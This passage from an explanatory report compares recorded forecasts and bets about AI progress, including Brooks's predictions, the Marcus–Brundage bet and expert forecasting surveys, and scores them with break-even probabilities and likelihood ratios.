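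His reason is that people in 2018 took "driverless" to mean that the car needed no human help. Waymo's cars can get guidance from remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests about dark traffic lights that the staff fell behind and cars blocked intersections. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for tasks like closing a door that a passenger left open.

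This difference is real. In 2018 Brooks also predicted that people would claim his events had happened early, and he said that his milestones for driverless cars were about sustainable businesses, not demonstrations. But he didn't mention remote help in the prediction itself, and he introduced the category seven years later, when he needed it to defend the prediction. Most passengers would say that they had taken a driverless taxi, and a neutral judge might well count the prediction as a miss.

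Brooks has since used the looser definition himself. He had predicted that such services wouldn't reach fifty of the hundred largest US cities before 2028, and in August 2026 he agreed to count services with remote operators. This barely affects his chances of being right, because Waymo was in five cities in 2025, planned to reach ten in 2026, and would then have to expand from ten cities to fifty in 2027. If he applied the same definition to his 2032 prediction, he would have to mark it wrong.

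Brooks's record also has a small flaw. He says he hasn't altered the original text, but in 2018 he predicted the first limited driverless taxi service no earlier than 2022, and in his later scorecards he lists the date as no earlier than 2021. The change is probably a slip, but it makes the prediction slightly easier to satisfy.

### What Brooks foresaw about language models

In 2018 Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027, and said that somebody was already working on it and had published papers. He counts large language models as that thing. ChatGPT became famous during 2023, and the paper that introduced its underlying design had appeared in June 2017. Brooks admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea that it would be language models. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out, he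 still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

A strict grader could deny Brooks credit because language models are a form of deep learning. He describes them as the same sort of networks with many more layers. But in 2018 he told a commenter that deep learning's techniques would survive and that he expected only the excitement to move to a new "poster child". That comment deserves more weight than the category he added in 2025, because he wrote it beforehand.

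Brooks was less successful when he wrote outside the tables. In January 2023 he predicted that language models "may find a niche" but that their novelty would wear off, as Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023) reports. A year later he warned that another AI winter might be "just around the corner", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Neither prediction gave a date. By the end of 2025 no winter had come, and OpenAI's revenue alone was running at about $20 billion a year, which seems too large for a niche. His claim that language models aren't the foundation for generally intelligent systems is still open.

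The tables contain little about when AGI will arrive. The most relevant predictions are that no robot will seem as intelligent as a dog before 2048, and that none will understand people as well as a six-year-old does before 2050. Nobody can grade these as correct for another two decades, though a robot that did either sooner would prove that prediction wrong.

### Retiring the tables

Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, graded seven more predictions in August, before their dates had arrived, and retired the long tables. Six of the seven predict that something will happen no earlier than 2027 or 2028. They include predictions about robots that give elderly people several kinds of physical help and robots that carry parcels through the front door. He argues that nobody will deploy these abilities by the end of 2027 because nobody has convincingly demonstrated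 them even in a laboratory.

Brooks is very likely right, and waiting would probably change nothing, but by marking his own predictions correct sixteen months early he relies on one forecast to confirm another. The seventh prediction is the 2026 date for frequent tourist flights. Brooks introduces it as one of two spaceflight predictions that events have guaranteed to be correct, but then explains that he was too optimistic, which makes it a miss by his own rules.

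Nineteen of Brooks's 2018 predictions remain. None is due before 2030, and five are marked "not in my lifetime". He will still review the three fields each January. He will also follow five newer predictions for the decade to 1 January 2036, which he posted in March 2025 in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. For example, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands". For language models, he expects a contest over mechanisms that "keep them boxed in".

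These five predictions have no dates other than the end of the decade, and they are much vaguer than the old ones. Brooks has since written that dexterity could improve markedly and still be pathetic. A grader in 2036 will have to decide what "pathetic" meant, whereas anyone can look up whether an old prediction, such as electric cars reaching 30% of sales, came true.

### Gary Marcus's yearly predictions

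Marcus publishes predictions for the coming year, so readers don't have to wait decades to check them. For 2025 he sorted them by high, medium and low confidence, which is less informative than a probability but more informative than what Brooks gives. His safest prediction, that AGI wouldn't arrive that year, was correct.

A more specific prediction used the tasks from his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus said that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. Of the twelve predictions Taylor graded, this was the only one she marked as simply correct. She thought that AI could perhaps do one of the tasks, on reading comprehension. The terms were clear and somebody other than Marcus did the grading, though few believers had expected AI to do five of the tasks so soon.

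He was wrong to suggest, with medium confidence, that the major AI companies' valuations might start to fall in 2025. OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and October. He had said a fall "could well" happen, so the miss is mild.

For 2026 Marcus again predicted no AGI, and wrote that domestic robots such as Tesla's Optimus would be "all demo and very little product". Brooks's August post supports the robot prediction so far, describing plenty of "humanoid theater" in homes that are really film sets, with wide clear walkways and nobody else around. But Brooks sells a different kind of robot, so he isn't neutral. "Very little product" also has no number attached, so if a company shipped five thousand household robots by December, people could still disagree about whether Marcus was right.

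### The two sides on the same terms

| Forecaster | What they specified | Who graded it | Main misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Event and deadline | Others | At least 41 years too early |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deadline; unclear whether about skill or jobs | Himself and others | Jobs grew; scan reading slower than he said |
| Amodei, 2025 | Deadline and percentage, but not whose code | Himself and Taylor | Wrong on the natural reading |
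| *AI 2027* | Numbers and dates for 2025 | Its own forecasters | Coding test; pace about a third too slow |
| Brooks, 2018 | 53 dates, mostly "no earlier than" | Himself | Waymo's taxis came early; several spaceflight dates were too early |
| Marcus, 2025 | One-year claims with rough confidence levels | Taylor, for one of them | AI valuations |

Almost nobody in the table gave a probability, so calculating their log scores would require inventing probabilities for them. Brooks and the *AI 2027* forecasters graded themselves more openly than most people do, and both admitted real errors. Each also had to decide how to treat an event that only partly matched the original wording, and the *AI 2027* forecasters had the advantage of a footnote written in advance.

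When believers missed, they nearly always predicted too early a date, though *AI 2027* slightly underestimated revenue. Brooks erred in both directions. These records don't show that skeptics forecast better, because the form of the predictions favors them. A believer who says "by 2021" is wrong if the event comes in 2022, while a skeptic who says "no earlier than 2021" is right even if it never comes. To treat them equally, a grader should ask both the same question, such as whether driverless taxis would be running in ten cities by 2025, and score both answers.

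The two sides' records can rarely be compared, because they mostly cover different things. Brooks's best predictions are about machines that move around in the physical world, where hardware, safety and old infrastructure slow progress. *AI 2027* mostly forecasts software, money and computer chips. Brooks could be right about household robots for the next twenty years while *AI 2027* turns out to be right about AI that writes code, so a percentage score for each wouldn't show who understood AI better.

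The two sides sometimes agreed when they forecast the same thing. Marcus expected the AI agents of 2025 to be enormously hyped and remain unreliable. *AI 2027* described that year's agents as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, with social media full of stories about tasks they had bungled. Both predictions held up well, but because they were so similar, they don't help decide between Marcus's view that AGI won't arrive this decade and *AI 2027*'s view that it could arrive in 2027.

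## Can a bet stand in for a written forecast?

Two people who bet against each other have to answer the same question, whereas Brooks and the *AI 2027* forecasters mostly answered different ones. They also have to agree on an event, a deadline and a way to settle disputes. But a bet rarely shows what probability either person assigns to the event, and people can have financial reasons for accepting or refusing a bet that have nothing to do with AI.

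On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who expects rapid progress in AI and had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

Suppose Brundage gives AI a probability p of doing eight tasks. He expects to gain 2,000p and to lose 20,000(1 − p), and these are equal when

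p = 20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%

If he cares only about the stakes, he should accept the bet only if he thinks AI's chance is above 91%. The break-even probability for a bet that an event will happen is the stake of the person betting on it divided by the sum of both stakes.

Marcus, on the other side of the bet, also breaks even at 91%. The bet looks good to him whether he thinks AI's chance is 1% or 90%, so his acceptance shows only that he puts it below 91%. He and Brundage later added a warning not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

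If AI does eight tasks, Marcus's log score could therefore be 0.11 (if he gave that outcome 90%) or 4.6 (if he gave it 1%), and nobody could tell which. Brundage's 91% is also less certain than it looks, because both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so he risks only the choice of charity. If he doesn't much mind where his $20,000 goes, he might have accepted the bet even if he thought the probability was only 70%.

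### The ten tasks

Marcus and Brundage sort the tasks by how capable a person would have to be to do them:

- An ordinary adult could follow a new film, follow a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn a new video game within hours.
- An expert could write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
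- Only the most capable people could write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays, make Nobel-caliber discoveries, or turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

An AI that did everything in the first two groups would complete six tasks, so Brundage also needs two of the four in the last group. Converting proofs is probably the easiest of those, but he would still need a prizewinning book, screenplay or discovery.

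A panel that Marcus and Brundage both agree on will decide the bet, which may take months. The judges will ask whether AI could feasibly do each task with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so AI can get credit for a task that nobody has tried. That avoids the problem with Metaculus' Atari game, but the judges have to estimate more. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to papers that rely mostly on mathematics already in formal libraries. The AI has to convert 20 out of 20 such papers.

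The bet is still open. When Jessica Taylor graded Marcus's prediction for 2025, she thought AI could perhaps do one of the tasks. OpenAI's computer-checked proofs of 2026 suggest progress on another, but the judges will want an AI to convert other people's proofs, in several areas of mathematics, without any failures. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. If they were right, his expected loss was about $16,000.

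### Bets that skeptics took

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet John McCarthy and other AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, the best program of the time, 3½–1½. He then offered $1,000 to the first program to beat him, and the magazine *Omni* added $4,000. Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989, but his 1968 forecast had covered only ten years.

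Recent skeptics have done worse. A 2022 forum post claimed a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called this strongly overstated and offered to bet against it. They offered even odds that at most one of several milestones would occur by 1 January 2026, according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a page on Manifold, where people trade forecasts for play money. The milestones included scores above 80% on every part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

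Two people accepted the bet. Matthew Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu that December, two years before the deadline. One of them explained on Manifold that his timelines had been too long. He had also offered even odds without noticing that he would lose unless progress slowed a lot compared with past trends. The loss is therefore partly evidence about how carefully they chose their milestones.

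Both men have since bet on the other side. In January 2023 Barnett bet against the economist Bryan Caplan, who had given ChatGPT a D on his labor economics midterm. Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. By 30 January 2029 he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett selects, and he wins $500 unless it gets an A on at least five. If Barnett thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok.

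Three months later a reader gave GPT-4 the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan admitted to "no small dismay" in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He had suspected that the answers were in the model's training data, but knowledgeable friends told him that the data hadn't changed. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded the answers himself and also gave an A, but he wasn't yet sure that GPT-4 could get an A on five exams out of six. Caplan's *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 then scored 74 out of 90 on the fall 2023 midterm, where 50 was enough for an A. Because this exam was new, it removed the worry about leaked answers. By February 2025 Manifold's traders gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning the bet.

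At even odds, Caplan only had to think that AI's chance was below 50%. His remark about new technologies suggests a figure nearer 5%. The terms of the bet fit a forecast of either 5% or 45%, but if he loses, his log score (lower is better) would be 3.0 for 5% and 0.8 for 45%.

Besiroglu's second bet was with Litt, in March 2025. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that Besiroglu bet $250 against Litt's $750 that by 2030 AI would write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt would judge the quality. He thought AI was quite likely to be involved in such a paper by then, but quite unlikely to produce one alone.

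Litt conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results. No AI had yet met the terms, but he expected one to do so very soon. He therefore settled the question with another forecast, as Brooks did when he retired his predictions early, though Litt ruled against himself. He explained that in 2025 the models already knew more mathematics than any person, and he had taken their failure to do good research as a sign that they lacked important abilities. They acquired some of those abilities faster than he expected and turned out not to need others. He had also assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he thinks is still false.

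In 2025, two Effective Altruism Forum users who post as Remmelt and Marcus bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. This Marcus is a trader and forecaster, not Gary Marcus. Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash, and Marcus pays $25,000 if there is. They count it as a crash if at least two of three things happen: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, or Nvidia's data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

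Unlike most bettors, Remmelt and Marcus also published their probabilities. Remmelt put the chance of a crash at about 25% and Marcus at about 4%, while the bet would break even at a probability of 16.7%. Given his own probability, each man could expect to profit, Remmelt by $2,500 on average and Marcus by $3,800.

Remmelt has effectively lost the bet. Both AI companies' revenues were far above those thresholds in 2025 and have grown a lot since, so at most one of the three conditions can still come true. But he had written that a crash was likely by 2029, and that the most plausible kind was a fall in investment while subscription revenue held up. The bet he accepted had an earlier deadline and a definition that would not count that kind of crash. His prediction for 2029 is still open, and on the published numbers, the absence of a crash by the end of 2026 favors Marcus by only 96 to 75,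 or about 1.3 to 1.

### Bets still open

The oldest open bet is between Mitch Kapor and Ray Kurzweil. In 2002 they each staked $10,000 on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, with the money going to charity. Their version of the test is strict, with judges questioning each contestant for two hours. In February 2025, traders on Manifold gave a machine a 63% chance of passing it by the deadline.

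Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of the largest recent bet, which the economist Benjamin Moll put together in August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't count.

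MacAskill's side of the bet breaks even at a probability of 20%, far above the superforecasters' median of 2.75% for such growth in world output before 2100. The two questions differ, since one country can grow faster than the world, but someone who accepted the superforecasters' figure would have been eager to take Moll's side.

The table gives the break-even probability for each bet with stated odds between a believer and a skeptic. The believer should think the event more likely than the figure shown, and the skeptic should think it less likely.

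| Bet | Believer's stake | Skeptic's stake | Break-even | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil v. Kapor | $10,000 | $10,000 | 50% | Open until 2029 |
| Two forum users v. Barnett and Besiroglu | Even odds | Even odds | 50% | Skeptics conceded in 2023 |
| Barnett v. Caplan | $500 | $500 | 50% | Open until January 2029 |
| Brundage v. Marcus | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% | Open until the end of 2027 |
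| Besiroglu v. Litt | $250 | $750 | 25% | Skeptic conceded in August 2026 |
| MacAskill's side v. Moll's | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% | Open until the end of 2033 |

### An offer that nobody settled

Freddie deBoer's offer to Scott Alexander in February 2026 shows that refusing a bet can mean little. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quotes deBoer offering to bet $5,000 that AI would not "meaningfully disrupt the economy" by 14 February 2029. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling quotes deBoer explaining that he chose economic measures because people can check them, whereas people can keep redefining AGI.

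Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists deBoer's seventeen conditions, and he loses if even one fails. Most allow a very wide range. Unemployment must not exceed 18%, the S&P 500 share index must not fall by more than 60% or rise by more than 225%, and the country's total output must stay between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026. None requires AI to be the cause of a failure, so a war or a pandemic could make him lose the bet.

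The traders gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning. A comment from an account that runs on an AI model suggested 85% to 90%, because deBoer would win even with unemployment at 17%. Another commenter complained that the economy could change more than it ever has in three years and still stay inside the limits. Yet deBoer could lose if a single occupational category lost half its jobs, which might happen in an otherwise ordinary economy. Commenters disagreed about whether "category" meant a broad group of occupations or something as narrow as interpreters and translators. When Manifold listed the conditions separately, its traders gave the occupational condition a 71% chance of holding, the lowest of those shown.

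TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), which summarizes an interview with deBoer and gives only his side, reports that Alexander countered with a ten-year bet and that the two hadn't reached an agreement. DeBoer saw the counteroffer as another retreat from an extravagant claim.

Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, published in June, gives a 25% chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. It also gives a 25% chance that AI would then take less than three years to do even half of those jobs. If the two are independent, the chance of both such AI by 2027 and such a fast spread is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, and even that spread might come after February 2029. Someone with these views should turn down an even bet on upheaval within three years, and could consistently ask for ten. But Alexander published these numbers four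 months after the offer, so they can't prove what he thought in February.

An even bet also tests only whether the other person's probability is above 50%. A believer who gave economic upheaval by 2029 a 30% chance would hold an alarming view but would still be right to refuse the bet. Similarly, one of Caplan's readers expected AI to become extremely useful but hesitated to take Barnett's side, doubting that anyone would design AI to pass exams.

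### The Mathematical Olympiad

Even a clear win for one side may be weak evidence. Around the start of 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued about whether AI would advance in sudden jumps, as Yudkowsky expected, or more smoothly. They looked for a question they disagreed on and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best high school students. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

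In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard, each solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky had said the higher number, so he won. But the likelihood ratio is 16/8, or 2, so a reader who had favored Christiano by 4 to 1 should still favor him by 2 to 1. (If Yudkowsky's "at least" concealed a much higher number, the ratio would be larger, but he didn't record one.)

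If Yudkowsky and Christiano had also bet money at odds halfway between their probabilities, with Yudkowsky staking $12 against Christiano's $88, Yudkowsky would have won more than seven times his stake. People would have remembered it as a lopsided win. But the payoff would have been large because both men thought gold unlikely, while how strongly a result favors one forecaster depends on the gap between their probabilities, which was modest. If no AI had won gold by 2025, the result would have favored Christiano even less strongly, by a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1.

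The result is also only indirect evidence about what they were arguing over, because an AI could reach gold through a sudden jump or through several years of steady improvement that both men had underestimated.

### What money does to a bet on AGI

A bet on AGI itself has a further problem that the bets above on exams, mathematics, revenue and growth do not, because AGI could change what money is worth to the winner. Suppose a believer gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and thinks that afterwards everyone will be so rich, or in so much trouble, that a dollar will matter a tenth as much to him. If he bets $100 at even odds, he has a 50% chance of losing $100 and a 50% chance of winning money worth only $10 to him. He should refuse odds of less than ten to one. A reader who applies the usual formula to those odds would conclude that he might give AGI as little as a 9% chance.

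MacAskill's side faces a mild version of this problem. Its members will collect only if the average American has just become at least 15% richer, and by then they will probably need the money less. They may therefore have wanted a somewhat better than 20% chance of winning before accepting the bet.

A bet's deadline matters too. Another of Caplan's bets is with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who suspects that AI will change the global economy dramatically but can't say whether for better or worse. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky has until the end of 2044 to win $5,000.

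If bettors hand their stakes to a third party, they lose what the money could have earned. Suppose a skeptic gives AGI a 5% chance within ten years and can stake $1,000 against a believer's $100. His expected gain is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or $45. But at 5% interest his $1,000 would have earned about $630 in that time, so he should refuse the bet even though the odds favor him.

If bettors keep their money until the end, each has to trust the other to pay. People die, go bankrupt and fall out, and someone who has just lost their job to AI may be unable to pay. Caplan and Barnett dealt with some of these risks by agreeing that Barnett would hand over his $500 at the start and that Caplan's heirs would keep it if either man died.

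The size of a stake is a poor guide to confidence. Ho put up $200,000 and Besiroglu put up $250, but this doesn't show that Ho was surer. When Marcus the trader argued that large bets make people more serious, a commenter replied that the stake matters only relative to the bettor's income. Remmelt seemed to agree, saying that his own income wasn't high. Someone with $3,000 in savings may sensibly decline to risk $2,000 on a claim she is 95% sure of.

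People also bet to protect themselves. Remmelt called his bet a hedge, because he planned to spend any winnings on organizing against weakened AI companies after a crash, when the money would be most useful to him. A translator who gives AI a 10% chance of destroying her job might pay for a bet that breaks even at 20%, just as people buy fire insurance that costs more than their expected loss. Readers who inferred her forecast from the odds would think she put the chance at 20% rather than 10%.

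### Paying the believer first

To avoid some of these problems, the skeptic can pay the believer at the start, and the believer can repay a larger sum if the event doesn't happen. The believer can then spend the money while it still matters to him, and doesn't have to collect anything after AI has made money worthless or killed everyone.

In 2017, Caplan and Yudkowsky made a bet like this about whether AI would end the world before 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if it doesn't. If both men ignored interest, the break-even probability would be 50%, because Yudkowsky would get $100 for certain and owe $200 half the time.

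Over thirteen years, however, interest changes the answer a great deal. If Yudkowsky could earn 3% a year above inflation, his $100 would grow to about $147, and he would break even with only a 27% chance of disaster:

147 = 200 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 27%

At 5.5% a year, the $100 would grow to $200. Anyone who could earn that return should accept Caplan's money even if they thought AI was perfectly safe. So should anyone who needs cash and can't get a lower rate from a bank. The bet works partly as a personal loan at about 5.5% above inflation, so it is weak evidence of Yudkowsky's median date.

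A skeptic who pays first also takes on the risk of default, and has to find someone who expects the world to end but is still saving to repay the bet in 2030. If Caplan thought there was a 20% chance that Yudkowsky wouldn't repay him, the $200 would be worth only $160 to him, even if he were certain that AI would do no harm.

A bettor who wants to reveal her probability can name a price and let the other person choose the side. Suppose a skeptic names 10% for AGI by 2035. She promises to pay $100 if it arrives to anyone who gives her $10 now, or $100 if it doesn't to anyone who gives her $90. If she believes the probability is 3%, she expects to pay out $97 on the promise she sells for $90, and if she believes it is 30%, she expects to pay out $30 on the one she sells for $10. She can expect to lose nothing on either side only if she names her true probability. She would still have to worry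 about interest, default and what a dollar will be worth after AGI. It would be simpler to write her probability next to the bet, as Remmelt and Marcus did.

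## How accurate have recorded forecasts of AI progress been?

Since 2021, several groups have asked dozens or hundreds of people to forecast the same measures of AI progress, and recorded the answers before anyone knew the results. Most of these forecasters underestimated how fast AI's test scores or AI companies' revenue would rise. Their forecasts for the wider economy were more accurate, and one group of forecasters overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

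### One day in June 2022

In August 2021, computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest to predict the best AI scores on four tests as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a site that typically pays people under a proper scoring rule, and each question carried $5,000 in prizes (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). Forecasters had to give a probability distribution over the possible scores as well as the most likely score.

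Forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022. It rose to 50.3%, a level they had expected only in 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of their forecasts. AI also did somewhat better than they expected at recognizing actions in videos, but somewhat worse at recognizing images altered to fool it.

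The 50.3% came from the model Minerva, whose developers published the result on 30 June, the day the contest closed. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the contest had closed a day earlier. When scores jump like this, a single announcement can decide whether a forecast for a fixed date looks too low or too high.

Other evidence suggests that the forecasters really were too pessimistic. Hypermind's website limited how wide a spread they could enter, but Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Its members gave AI only about a 25% chance of beating 50.3% by 2026. Steinhardt had expected slower progress on MATH than the contest forecast, and he suspects that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse. He can't check this because those researchers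 hadn't recorded any forecasts.

In July 2022, after the Minerva results, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score that June was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Hypermind forecasters had an extra month but were again far too low on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranks himself and Metaculus roughly level at the top, with Hypermind at the bottom. This ranking is based on two questions and includes his own forecasts.

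### Experts and superforecasters

Steinhardt ranked two more groups in the middle, with AI experts above superforecasters. Both had taken part in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. He had to judge them partly by Metaculus' later forecasts, because the two groups had predicted scores for 2024 and 2030, not 2023.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, and its 169 participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that experts and superforecasters had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. The last column divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters'.

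| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The experts' figure for Olympiad gold is close to Paul Christiano's 8%. Both groups were badly surprised, the superforecasters more so.

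If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. If they were perfectly correlated, they would provide about as much evidence as one question, and the ratio would be between 2 and 4.

The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, because the experts did worse on other topics. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million.

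The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Some of their advantage on AI may therefore come from the optimism that draws people into a field rather than greater knowledge of it.

Individual superforecasters and experts also failed to beat two simple formulas, predicting no change and extending the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. But predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for the four AI results. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

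### Forecasts for the end of 2025

At the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey that AI Digest had promoted through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three in four said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
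|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
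| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for the five tests look good, and the group even overestimated progress on software bugs. The FrontierMath median was almost exactly right, but this is less impressive than it looks because it combined two groups that erred in opposite directions. People who answered before OpenAI announced o3 were about 30% too low, and people who answered afterwards were about 10% too high.

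Of the five, Cybench had the least accurate forecasts. Some respondents hadn't looked at how fast scores were already rising. Others thought companies wouldn't publish high scores, because these might suggest that a model could carry out real cyberattacks. These respondents were forecasting what companies would publish as well as what AI could do.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The outdated starting figure explains some of this, but revenue grew 4.8 times in a year even from the corrected figure, and many respondents had expected it to double or triple. The group's forecast of public concern was too high. A few respondents expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the top problem, usually because they thought AI would be taking jobs by then.

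AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. A fourth question covered persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category. The average Brier score on the three is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Most of the error came from the weapons forecast. Many respondents had reasoned that AI couldn't invent a new threat, but overlooked that a model could also be rated "high" for giving useful help to somebody with basic training.

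Some respondents gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Across the seven questions in the table, they gave 906 usable ranges, and about 77% of these contained the result. The share was 58% for revenue and 87% for software bugs. Because the 906 ranges cover only seven results, one or two surprises could have changed the overall share a lot.

### The LEAP panel and 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public every month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The table compares some of the panel's forecasts with results by the autumn of 2026. The FrontierMath forecast comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the coding forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts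 and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The other forecasts and most of the results come from Todd, a member of the panel.

| Measure | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts: 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% by early 2026 |
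| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The coding result is weaker evidence than it looks. When the panel made its forecasts, the hard set contained only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five, or 33%. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number AI could already solve. The problems also change every few months, and the forecast will be graded on AI's best score, even if later models do worse on a harder set.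 With so few problems, a set that happens to be easy for AI could inflate that score. Todd gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%, and the two figures may come from different sets.

Any review before the deadline is also more likely to find underestimates than overestimates. A record score can't fall, so a forecast for December can be proved too low by April, but not too high until the year ends. Todd now thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high, but nobody can mark it wrong yet. Early review doesn't explain the FrontierMath result, though. The experts gave AI an even chance of reaching 75% by 2030, and it was at 94% more than three years before that.

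### Unsolved mathematics

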